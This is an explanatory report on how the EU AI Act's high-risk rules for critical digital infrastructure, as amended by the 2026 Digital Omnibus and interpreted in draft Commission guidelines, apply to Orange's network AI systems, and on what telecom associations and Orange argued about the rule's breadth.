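# Orange and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for critical digital infrastructure

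## What the AI Act says about AI in telecom networks

Orange is a French telecommunications group, the successor to the state monopoly France Télécom. It reported revenue of €40.3 billion and about 291 million customers for 2024. It runs fixed and mobile networks in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, as well as data centres and a cloud business. It uses AI to plan its networks, predict faults, save energy and handle customer queries.

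Some of that software could fall under the European Union's strictest rules for AI short of a ban. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. It is hard to decide which AI systems inside a network are safety components. Legislators changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026, before the high-risk rule had applied to anyone.

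### Two routes to high-risk status

The Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. The next level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only if the systems meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as a chatbot on an operator's help page, are subject to transparency requirements, and most other systems face few requirements or none.

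Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Article 6(1) deals with products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and radio equipment. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, a safety component meets the test if it is an AI system, it goes into a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

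Article 6(1) concerns the phones and home routers a telecom operator sells more than its network. The Covington lawyers described a dispute over whether, for example, an AI intrusion detector in a home router would fall under it. EU radio equipment law requires an outside assessment of such a router only when its maker has not fully applied a published standard, and there was no agreement on whether that met the third condition. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since narrowed the problem. Under its new Article 6(1c), the condition is not met if the law requires the outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The intrusion detector seems likely to benefit, since it guards against harm to networks and data.

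The provision that applies to networks is Article 6(2), which makes an AI system high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas from biometrics to the courts. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a later assessment. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning before the system goes into service and register the system in an EU database. The exception never applies to AI that profiles individuals.

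### Annex III, point 2, and the CER list

The critical infrastructure entry in the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) covers AI that is meant to work as a safety component in running road traffic, utilities (electricity, gas, heating and water) or critical digital infrastructure.

The entry does not spell out what critical digital infrastructure is. For that the reader has to go to Recital 55, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, which refers to point 8 of the annex to the CER Directive. That law, the European Union's *Resilience of Critical Entities Directive* (2022), obliges member states to identify the organisations that provide essential services and to see that they can withstand disruption. Point 8 of its annex has nine entries:

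- internet exchange points
- providers of domain name system services
- registries of top-level domains
- cloud computing services
- data centre services
- content delivery networks
- trust services, such as electronic signatures
- public electronic communications networks
- publicly available electronic communications services

The last two entries cover Orange's fixed and mobile networks and the services that run over them, while separate entries cover its cloud business and data centres.

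Recital 55 refers to the CER Directive's list, not to a member state's separate decision to identify a particular company as a critical entity. The reference also does not import the CER Directive's obligations. Recital 31 of the EU's general cybersecurity law, *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, exempts digital infrastructure companies from most of those obligations because NIS2 already covers the same matters.

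Being on the list settles very little about whether a given AI system is high-risk. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an article for energy and water operators, rightly emphasizes that this depends on whether the AI performs a safety function, and not only on whether the company runs critical infrastructure.

### What counts as a safety component

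Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" for the product or AI system it belongs to, or if its failure or malfunction endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The 2024 text did not define "safety function". Recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus acknowledges that this lack of clarity risked extending the high-risk label beyond what the dangers justified.

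Under the amendment, a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Recital 7 leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, which sounds like much of what a telecom operator does with AI. But Article 6(1b) restores the failure test, under which a system whose malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless of Article 6(1a).

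An operator might use an AI tool to shift traffic between mobile cells and relieve congestion. The tool's purpose is performance, so it has no safety function. But if a fault in it could take down every cell in a district, people there might be unable to call an ambulance, and on a literal reading of Article 6(1b) the high-risk rules would still cover the tool. For telecom networks, the main uncertainty in the text is whether the legislators had dangers like a lost emergency call in mind.

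Recital 55 suggests a narrower answer. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that "directly protect" the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of persons and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its two examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The traffic tool provides no such direct protection, and the more the network depends on it, the less it fits the description. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also place network optimisation and load prediction outside the rule.

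An operator should be careful about relying on Recital 55 alone. Recitals help interpret EU law but are not binding, and the Court of Justice does not allow them to override the wording of an article. The Digital Omnibus changed related articles but not the recital itself, so the binding text still has no equivalent to the recital's phrase about systems that the infrastructure can function without.

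The exclusion for cybersecurity has the same weakness, because its clearest statement is in a recital. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. This would exclude an AI system that watches network traffic for intruders, but the word "solely" means that a tool that also monitors a site's power supply or physical access would lose the exclusion. Legislators did not include cybersecurity in the list of excluded functions they wrote into Article 6(1a) in 2026. An intrusion detector is probably not a safety component anyway, because its purpose is to protect data and systems rather than people.

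Recital 55 also gives the reasons for the whole entry, which are that a failure may put life and health at risk "at large scale" and cause "appreciable disruptions" in social and economic activity. Of these, the definition includes only the danger to life and health. A network outage that stops a city's shops from taking card payments is a disruption, but it does not by itself endanger anyone's health or safety.

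### How critical digital infrastructure entered the text

In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, this entry covered only road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It did not mention digital infrastructure.

The addition came from the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, drafted the first, partial compromise that November. It added to Annex III any AI meant to control digital infrastructure or to serve as one of its safety components (Council of the EU, 2021). The presidency worked from the written comments of 18 member states, which it had requested on 5 October, according to the Council of the EU. France, Orange's home state and largest shareholder, was one of the 17 governments whose comments appear in the Council of the EU's consolidated table of 18 November, *Artificial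 Intelligence Act* (2021).

The Slovenian wording was broader than the eventual law. It put no qualifier on "digital infrastructure", and it would have made AI that controls a network high-risk whether or not the AI protected anyone. Over the following year the governments narrowed it. Their negotiating position of 6 December 2022 dropped the reference to control and added "critical" before "digital infrastructure". A recital, which already contained the fire alarm example and the cybersecurity exclusion, linked the phrase to the list in the CER Directive, which was signed a few days later. Press coverage at the time, such as ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed critical digital infrastructure among the Council's additions.

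Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It kept the words "critical digital infrastructure" but grouped them with the utilities, and moved road traffic into a separate line with rail and air traffic. Parliament and the Council therefore agreed before negotiations began that digital infrastructure belonged on the list. Their compromise of 9 December 2023 follows the Council's single-sentence entry. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

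Recital 55 gives no telecom-specific reason for the governments' addition. In 2021 the Commission had justified the entry by the danger to life and health and the disruption that a failure could cause, and the Council extended that sentence to digital infrastructure. The governments most likely wanted consistency with the CER Directive, which they were negotiating at the same time and which covers digital infrastructure as one of its eleven sectors. The Council did not give this reason itself, so it remains an inference from the cross-reference.

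### Duties, fines and dates

Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. A deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties, including supervising it. Orange can be either, depending on whether it builds a tool or buys one. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises Article 99(4) as setting a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching most of these duties. The higher figure applies to large companies, so Orange's maximum would be about €1.2 billion based on its 2024 revenue.

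These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Recital 40, technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. Bayern Innovativ notes that other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules for chatbots.

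In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. That seems too harsh for telecom operators, because the amended definition explicitly excludes performance tools, which the 2024 text did not. Her criticism is fair for the failure test, which is unchanged and is the part most likely to cover a network system.

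The sixteen-month delay also matters more than it might appear, because of a grace period in Article 111(2). A high-risk system that is already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The date of the first unit decides, so an operator could go on installing identical units of the same model afterwards. (Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

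Significant changes are harder to identify in software that engineers retrain every few weeks. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment. A system that went into service before the deadline will often have no such assessment to compare with.

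## What operators and Orange argued about the breadth of the rule

Two trade associations have made most of the telecom sector's detailed case for a narrow rule. ETNO, which later renamed itself Connect Europe, represents Europe's large telecom operators, and the GSMA represents mobile operators worldwide. Orange belongs to both, but their papers are compromises among many companies, so they are weak evidence of what Orange itself wanted. Orange has been much less specific in its own name.

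### The associations' early papers

The argument predates the AI Act. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper proposing that an AI application should count as high-risk if both its sector and the particular use were risky. The association ETNO supported this double test in its reply, *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but could not tell whether an operator that uses AI to guarantee the quality of a hospital's connection would need a conformity assessment before selling that service. It proposed counting only harm "directly posed by the system itself", arguing that otherwise the same software could be high-risk in one place and not in another.

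Losing a hospital's network connection might indirectly injure a patient, for example if doctors cannot retrieve a scan. Much of the later disagreement about networks is over whether the law should count such indirect harm.

The Commission's 2021 proposal replaced risky sectors with the list of uses in Annex III. The *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, written that year, welcomed the change because a list of uses is more predictable than a list of sectors, but objected that Annex III was static. A chatbot that answers job applicants' questions could fall under the same entry as one that decides whom to hire, although only the second can do much damage. The two associations wanted each system's risk level to depend on its context, intended purpose and possible harm. They also suggested considering what the system decides, whether it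 learns by itself, and how transparent it is.

This is hard to reconcile with ETNO's position a year earlier. If risk depends on context, the same software can be high-risk in a hospital's connection and harmless elsewhere, the result ETNO had wanted to avoid.

The 2021 paper does not discuss critical infrastructure, probably because the Commission's entry did not yet cover digital infrastructure. Its telecom examples include network planning, pricing and customer service. Article 6(3) of the final Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk. This gave the associations much of what they had asked for, but it does not show that their paper led to the exception.

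In February 2023, while Parliament was still working on its position, GSMA and ETNO (2023) replied to a draft report by BEREC, the body of EU telecom regulators, that described six uses of AI in telecoms. The associations considered all six fundamentally low-risk, since they mostly optimise network performance. They added that telecom security law already covers these tools, that staff often supervise them, and that much of the AI comes built into suppliers' equipment.

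They wrote one short paragraph on critical digital infrastructure itself, because BEREC had left the question out of its report. They said that network AI "should not as a rule be categorised as high risk".

The phrase "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, which the associations did not specify. They also relied mainly on the tools' purpose, but a tool with a harmless purpose can still meet the failure test.

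### Arcep's interviews

Arcep, the French telecom regulator, gave a less partisan account in *L’intelligence artificielle et les réseaux télécom* (June 2025). Its staff interviewed the four main French operators (Orange, SFR, Bouygues Telecom and Free), equipment makers, technology companies and researchers for the report.

Few of the operators seemed to know the AI Act in detail. Their main question was how to interpret it, particularly what "safety component" means in a telecom network. Arcep observed that a broad reading could cover many parts of a network, namely those whose malfunction would stop the network from working, and concluded that the term needed clarifying.

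Arcep did not attribute this concern to any one company, and it cautioned that the note did not necessarily reflect the views of the people it had met, so the note does not establish that Orange raised the point. The worry about breadth was still more than a lobbying position, since a regulator with no compliance costs read the definition in much the same way.

Operators told Arcep that they expected their suppliers to comply with the Act and take responsibility for certification. Arcep agreed that most of the duties fall on suppliers, but pointed out that an operator takes on responsibilities for the software it develops itself. Some operators also wondered what the Act would mean for autonomous networks, which are meant to run with very little human intervention.

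### What the associations asked of the Digital Omnibus

Connect Europe and the GSMA made their fullest argument in October 2025, when the Commission was collecting views on simplifying its digital laws. In *Connect Europe and the GSMA views on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), they complained of vague definitions and an unclear scope for communications networks. They warned that without clarification, standards bodies and national authorities might each interpret the rules differently. That would be a practical problem for Orange, which operates in eight European countries.

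Their central point was that safety is different from security. Security is about keeping systems and data available, intact and confidential, while safety is about preventing harm to people and property. An AI system that detects intruders on a network serves security, so in their view it should not count as a safety component. They also asked lawmakers to leave out components designed solely to prevent any of the following:

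- indirect or consequential damage, which does not result directly from a product's failure
- non-physical damage, such as moral harm or infringements of rights
- damage caused by third parties

Excluding non-physical damage would change little, because the Act's definition already refers to health, safety and property. Excluding indirect damage would matter far more. If an outage prevents a sick person from calling an ambulance, the harm is arguably indirect, because the illness causes it and the outage only delays treatment. The third exclusion could cover sabotage and cyberattacks, including attacks that put people in danger.

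These exclusions still would not have settled the question of failure. They apply to components designed to prevent harm, and a traffic-balancing tool is not designed for that. The definition that Connect Europe and GSMA proposed in the same paper would have excluded such a tool, because it requires a safety component to play "a direct role" in protecting people, infrastructure or property. This definition is close to Recital 55, which they quoted in support, but it leaves out the part of Article 3(14) that deals with failure.

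The October paper also asked for a one-year delay, on the grounds that companies could not start compliance work until the technical standards were ready. When the Commission proposed a postponement in November, the associations called it pragmatic, according to *Telecoms associations welcome Digital Omnibus but call for broader simplification*, a report by the digital policy project CADE.

The Commission had proposed that the duties for Annex III systems should start six months after standards and other support became available. Connect Europe and the GSMA asked for a full year in *Connect Europe and the GSMA views on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (December 2025). They also asked for a single deadline of August 2028 for both Annex III systems and AI in regulated products. Because the original deadline of 2 August 2026 was approaching, they wanted lawmakers to move the dates into a separate,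 faster law.

The final Digital Omnibus on AI gave them part of this:

| Request | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules by one year | October 2025 | Met. Annex III duties start sixteen months late, on 2 December 2027 |
| Define "safety component" more precisely | October 2025 | Partly met. Performance tools are outside the definition unless their failure would endanger health and safety |
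| Exclude cybersecurity tools in the law itself | October 2025 | Partly met for radio equipment. For networks the exclusion is still only in Recital 55 |
| Leave a full year between standards and duties | December 2025 | Not guaranteed. The law sets fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
| Set one deadline, August 2028 | December 2025 | Not met for Annex III systems. Only AI in regulated products has until then |
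| Adopt the new dates before August 2026 | December 2025 | Met, with six days to spare |
| Put the dates in a separate law | December 2025 | Not met. One regulation changed both the dates and the definitions |

The associations had also welcomed a proposal to stop registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the registration duty.

The change to the definition probably helps operators most, since a delay only helps for a while. Yet the associations' December paper does not mention safety components. It focuses entirely on timing and contains no evidence that the associations pushed for the wording legislators eventually chose.

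All these papers lack numbers, which weakens them. The associations warned repeatedly of disproportionate burdens but did not estimate how many network systems a broad reading would cover or what compliance would cost an operator. Even a reader who accepts, as Arcep did, that the definition was unclear cannot judge how much harm this was doing.

### What Orange said in its own name

Orange's own statements are much more general. Before the new European Parliament and Commission took office, Orange (2024) published its requests to them in *Manifesto 2024 d'Orange pour le nouveau mandat*. In it, Orange says that it uses AI to manage its network, for cybersecurity and in dealing with customers, and that it will do so more. Orange asks for the AI Act to be applied in a fully harmonised way that supports innovation.

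The passage does not mention high-risk systems, safety components or critical digital infrastructure. The five proposals at the end of that chapter concern mergers, privacy rules, market regulation, the relationship with large internet platforms, and spectrum and consumer law, not the AI Act. Harmonised application only requires every country to apply the same rule, whether broad or narrow.

Orange lobbies on AI regulation, which it lists on its public affairs page among the topics on which it shares its views with institutions and regulators. It says it meets representatives of the Commission, Parliament and the Council in Brussels, and also works through the associations it belongs to. It is registered in the EU Transparency Register and with the HATVP, the French authority that oversees lobbying. Orange does not state on its public affairs page what it asks for on Annex III, point 2.

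Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence on 16 April 2026, three months before the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Christel Heydemann* (2026), her opening statement criticised the accumulation of reporting duties and then turned to four European files of direct concern to Orange, which did not include the AI Act. The four were the planned Digital Networks Act, the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the allocation of satellite frequencies, and the carbon price for cable-laying ships.

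This should not be given too much weight, because the inquiry was about France's dependence on foreign technology and a chief executive would naturally choose examples that fitted. But her opening statement, the manifesto's passage on the AI Act and the public affairs page take no position on point 2. It would therefore be wrong to present the associations' three exclusions, or their request for August 2028, as Orange's own, though Orange may well agree with them.

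### The case for a wide rule

Member states put digital infrastructure on the list, and Parliament kept it there, for a reason that the associations never fully answered. The dangers cited in Recital 55 clearly apply to telecom networks, because people use them to call the emergency services, and hospitals, power companies and banks need them to operate.

On 2 June 2021 a software fault in Orange's network stopped many people in France from reaching the emergency services for several hours. Heydemann testified about another failure, in which a seabed earthquake cut three submarine cables off Côte d'Ivoire and left three of the countries where Orange operates without service. Orange needed up to 24 hours to restore minimal traffic over a land route. AI caused neither failure, but both make it hard to treat the harm from an outage as too remote to count. In its manifesto, Orange itself describes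 digital infrastructure and services as having become critical.

Arcep noted that the complexity of AI systems creates new threats to network reliability, and that attackers could manipulate a system's input data or algorithms to make a network malfunction. It considered such attacks unlikely, because they require detailed knowledge of the model and its data, but too serious to ignore.

Some of the best evidence for a wide rule comes from GSMA and ETNO, Orange's associations, which wanted to keep it narrow. In their reply to BEREC, they complained that operators cannot always test a supplier's AI properly before using it, because the supplier decides when to release updates. They added that operators depend on the supplier's willingness to explain how a model works. High-risk status would help, because Article 13 of the Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to tell deployers how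 accurate it is, what its limits are and how people should oversee it. A wide rule would therefore give some bargaining power to a company like Orange, which buys much of its network equipment.

There are also good arguments against a broad rule. AI already makes networks more reliable, for instance by detecting early signs of a fault, and Arcep expects it to strengthen their resilience and security. If a broad rule delayed such tools, it could cause some of the outages it was meant to prevent. Operators also have security duties under other laws, so the AI Act need not deal with every cause of an outage. A definition that covers anything capable of stopping a network would apply to much ordinary software once someone added machine learning to it.

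These points support excluding most optimisation tools, as the Commission's draft guidelines do. They are less convincing for a system that can reconfigure thousands of mobile cells without human approval. Such a system could well be high-risk under the associations' 2021 standard, which was based on context and actual harm, but it would not be under their 2025 standard, because it plays no direct role in protecting people.

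Whether a human controls the tool may be a better test of risk than whether the harm it causes is direct or indirect. A tool that recommends a change to an engineer is much less dangerous than one that makes the change itself, and the associations relied on human supervision when they told BEREC that network AI was low-risk. That argument will weaken as operators automate. In its manifesto, Orange looks forward to "automated and intelligent" networks powered by AI. Engineers would have fewer chances in such networks to catch a mistake before it reached customers.

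## Which of Orange's systems would be high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places a system under Annex III based on its intended purpose. Putting a person in charge of the system does not change that purpose, so human control has little effect on the classification. For critical infrastructure, the purpose must be physical protection. Most AI in a telecom network has other purposes, so most of the AI Orange uses would probably not be high-risk under the draft.

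The guidelines will not be binding, and the European Commission cautions that its examples are not exhaustive and may change. But Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need to document its reasons.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the latest official developments under the Act without mentioning a final version. The draft therefore remains the best guide to the Commission's thinking, but it predates the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which complicates the hardest case below.

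### The three conditions

The draft leaves only "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status for infrastructure, in the words of the law firm behind McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). A system has to meet three conditions:

1. It must be a safety component. For infrastructure, this means that it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could physically harm people or damage property.
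2. Its intended use must be in managing and operating infrastructure of a listed kind. For Orange, that means networks, equipment or facilities necessary for one of the nine digital services on the CER Directive's list.
3. The organisation that uses it must be a critical entity, meaning that a member state has identified it as one under the CER Directive.

Most telecom systems would fail the first condition. In paragraph 184, the European Commission lists six functions that can satisfy it: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, and controlling or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs, supports, organises or optimises does not qualify.

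The emphasis on physical integrity favours telecom operators. A fault in the software that runs a gas or water network can burst a pipe, but a bad configuration file that makes a mobile network drop every call leaves its equipment physically intact.

The Commission also leaves out components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties. Connect Europe and the GSMA had asked for both exclusions in October 2025. They had also asked it to exclude indirect damage. The Commission did not do so explicitly, but it uses the word "directly" throughout its list of six functions, which has much the same effect.

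Under paragraph 186, whoever classifies a system should also consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. The Commission does not explain how much weight to give this. If a data centre ran an AI fire alarm alongside ordinary smoke detectors, then on a generous reading the detectors would mean the AI alarm was not high-risk. The Commission almost certainly did not intend this, because a fire alarm is its only example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure.

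Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), another law firm's commentary, makes the opposite complaint about the draft's treatment of regulated products, calling the Commission's reading of the outside-assessment condition in Article 6(1) expansive. This criticism applies to equipment such as the routers Orange sells, not to the running of its network.

### The critical-entity condition

Under the condition about critical entities, McCann FitzGerald note, a system that is high-risk at a critical entity is not high-risk at a company that no government has identified as critical. Orange operates in Europe largely through separate national companies, so the same tool could be high-risk in one country and not in another. ETNO objected to this kind of result in 2020, although the difference then came from the customer rather than the operator's legal status.

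The legal basis for the condition is not very strong. The European Commission derives the condition from Article 3(62) of the Act, which borrows the CER Directive's definition of critical infrastructure. The Commission paraphrases that definition as covering an asset, facility, network or system "which is necessary for the provision of the essential services", so the definition depends on what the asset does. Recital 55 likewise refers to the directive's general categories, such as cloud providers, and not to the particular companies that governments have identified. A court could conclude that a large public mobile network is critical infrastructure even if no government has formally identified its operator.

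A supplier has to classify its product before selling it, but may not know which customers are critical entities, because that status may be confidential. The Commission says that a customer can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its contract without explaining why, and that suppliers can choose to meet the rules for all customers. An operator as large as Orange could demand compliance, but a small one would probably have to accept what the supplier offers.

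Whether systems in Orange's French networks are high-risk depends largely on how France applies the CER Directive. The cases below assume that Orange, or the national company concerned, is a critical entity. If it is not, none of its systems would be high-risk under the draft's reading of point 2.

### Why the Article 6(3) exemption rarely helps

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expect the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, and the logic of the test supports that view. A program that sorts alarms for an engineer does preparatory work, but it needs no exemption because it does not itself protect anything physical and so is not a safety component. A program that triggers a fire suppression system protects something physical, and its task is too important to count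 as preparatory.

Maintenance tools may be an exception. A tool that detects a worn part can count as a safety component even if it only triggers an inspection. Triggering an inspection looks like preparatory work, so the tool's provider could try to rely on Article 6(3).

Adding a human reviewer is not enough to obtain the exemption. Under paragraph 71 of the draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

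The Commission's examples are less strict about this than its general rules. One is a tool that predicts power cuts and warns grid control centre staff, who can then switch loads. The Commission places it outside the high-risk category partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the staff more options. That reason would not apply if the tool switched the loads itself. So in practice human control does affect the outcome, because it bears on whether a system protects anything "directly".

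### Easy cases

Three of the five cases below come from the Commission's examples. The other two are inferences, because the draft has no telecom example that fits them.

| System | Likely result under the draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fire control in a data centre | High-risk | Commission's example |
| Load prediction, network optimisation and trouble tickets | Not high-risk | Commission's example |
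| Detecting intruders on a network | Not high-risk | Commission's example |
| Detecting faults in mobile-site batteries and cooling | Usually not high-risk | Inference from other sectors |
| A network that repairs itself | Not high-risk, though the Act's wording leaves doubt | Inference from the general test |

The fire control example refers to cloud computing centres, where the alarm protects both the building and the people in it. The example applies quite directly to Orange, which has a cloud business. The same treatment should presumably extend to ordinary data centres and telephone exchanges, since a fire there is just as dangerous and the services they support are on the same list.

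The optimisation examples cover much of what telecom operators do with AI. Arcep, the French regulator, found that machine learning already helps mobile operators predict traffic in each cell, group sites by type to improve their settings, and save energy by switching off frequency bands at quiet times. Arcep did not say which of these techniques Orange uses.

According to Arcep, all the companies that run France's fibre networks, which would include Orange, use image recognition to check technicians' photographs of their work. The software checks several dozen points, such as whether a cable has the right label or a connection follows the right route, with a certainty of 90 to 99%. The Commission considers that a closely similar system in electricity, which checks photographs of newly installed meters, has no direct safety function.

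Software that switches off frequency bands is slightly harder to classify, because it changes the network. The Commission treats road software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flows. But traffic lights prevent collisions, and nothing comparable to a collision happens when a mobile site loses part of its capacity.

The rule does not cover tools whose only purpose is cybersecurity. The European Commission gives four examples, including decoy systems that lure attackers and software that detects unauthorised access.

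In the electricity sector, the Commission counts cameras, radar and drone control systems as high-risk when they directly protect the infrastructure. By analogy, AI cameras that guard an Orange data centre against intruders could be high-risk too. But the Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, and intruders are third parties. The exclusion and the electricity example contradict each other as written, and the final version should correct one of them.

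### Batteries and cooling

Arcep reported that some mobile operators, which it again did not name, use machine learning to spot abnormal behaviour in the batteries and air conditioning at their sites before the equipment fails. The draft gives unclear guidance on this ordinary use of AI.

Paragraph 184(b) seems to cover it. A system has a safety function if it detects maintenance needs that, if neglected, could directly endanger the infrastructure's physical integrity and lead to physical harm or damage. The Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether physical parts have worn out.

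Two of its sector examples suggest the opposite. Predictive maintenance for road infrastructure is not high-risk, because it is one of several precautions and the road system can function without it. Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines is not high-risk either, because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

The backup rule is the most plausible way to reconcile these passages. A maintenance tool would be a safety component if it were the main safeguard against a worn part causing an accident, but not if other safeguards would catch the problem. The European Commission does not state this as a rule, though, and some of its other examples are hard to reconcile on any principle. For electricity grids, it treats one system that detects anomalies in operating data to support decisions as high-risk, and another that detects anomalies for a human operator to check as not high-risk.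 The difference may be that the high-risk system concerns critical functions such as grid stability, but a company would struggle to classify its own product from these two descriptions.

Whether a tool for a mobile site is high-risk should depend on the danger it is meant to detect. A battery that no longer holds its charge will let the site lose service in a power cut, but it won't damage the site. A battery that overheats can start a fire, which could destroy the site and injure anyone nearby. A tool for finding weak batteries would therefore be outside the rule, while a tool for preventing battery fires could be inside it unless the battery also had an independent cut-off. The same distinction applies to air conditioning. Its failure will usually just make the equipment shut down, but a tool meant to prevent dangerous overheating would come closer to being covered.

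Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on how its supplier describes it. The European Commission looks for a system's intended purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. A supplier that advertises its battery monitor as fire protection may give it a safety function that its engineers did not intend. Orange would benefit from checking brochures as well as software, especially if it plans to sell or rebrand a tool it has developed.

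### A network that repairs itself

Arcep expects fixed networks to become more autonomous, with AI finding and repairing faults before customers notice them. Some operators deploying such software have started with detecting anomalies, and intend to move on to diagnosing them and then to fixing security, performance or congestion problems.

The Commission's draft gives no example of such a system. A similar-sounding function, one of the six in the draft, includes AI that controls the behaviour of infrastructure and adjusts its operation, but it only counts if its purpose is to limit physical harm by protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity. Software that reroutes traffic around a failed server protects a service, so under the draft it would not be a safety component, however much of the network it controlled.

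That would change if the software also controlled something physical, such as the cooling or emergency power in a data centre. Under paragraph 75, AI systems configured to work together for a high-risk purpose count as one system. This includes AI agents that coordinate their actions. So Orange could not avoid the rules by presenting detection, diagnosis and repair as three separate tools. It could keep the traffic software outside the rules only if that software was separable and did not contribute to the safety purpose.

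### Whether lost service is enough

It is less clear whether a self-repairing network could be high-risk simply because of what would happen if it failed. AI did not cause Orange's June 2021 emergency-call outage, so the outage is only an analogy. But a repair system that spread a faulty change through the servers handling calls could cut people off from the emergency services in the same way, and much faster than an engineer could.

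The draft gives several reasons to think that this would not be enough. In discussing road traffic software, the European Commission accepts that a function may affect the availability of a service without being inherently responsible for harmful outcomes. A clearer example is a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the power supply, but it does not classify the system as high-risk, because there is no direct link to potential harm. Losing electricity can be at least as dangerous as losing a telephone connection, so a network operator could reasonably expect the same treatment.

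The structure of Annex III offers some further support. Point 5(d) is a separate entry for AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. Legislators clearly considered emergency calls, but they did not write an entry for the software that carries them.

However, in another example, the Commission treats a traffic control system that communicates with road users as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. By the same reasoning, a failed call for an ambulance should count as a danger too. The comparison is imperfect because the traffic system can also cause collisions, and the Commission might have classified it as high-risk for that reason alone.

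The Act's wording is the bigger problem for the narrow reading. Under Article 3(14), a system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The European Commission applies both tests in its chapter on regulated products, where an AI system in a gas boiler is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even if its purpose is to save energy. Endangerment includes preventing "a protective response" but not "minor service degradation" or inconvenience without a safety hazard. An outage that blocks emergency calls for hours is more than minor degradation.

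In the infrastructure chapter of its draft guidelines, the Commission almost entirely drops the failure test and requires a protective function instead. That position was open to question in May and is harder to defend now, because the European Union added Article 6(1b) after the draft came out. The new provision restates the failure test, even for performance tools, in words not limited to regulated products. Guidelines can interpret the provision but cannot remove it.

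The new provisions on performance tools may take effect later than the duties for Annex III systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, gives their start date as 2 August 2028, eight months after those duties. This would not settle the question in operators' favour, because Article 3(14) contains the failure test regardless.

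A sensible reading would distinguish between network tools by how likely their failure is to block emergency calls. The Commission's standard for products is that the danger must be more than theoretical. If a tool shuts down one operator's mobile cells, a phone can usually place an emergency call over a competitor's network, so the danger to life is limited. A fault in the central systems that connect calls to the emergency services may have no such backup. Under the Act's wording, the case for high-risk status is strongest for an AI system that can change those central systems without approval, though the draft would leave it out.

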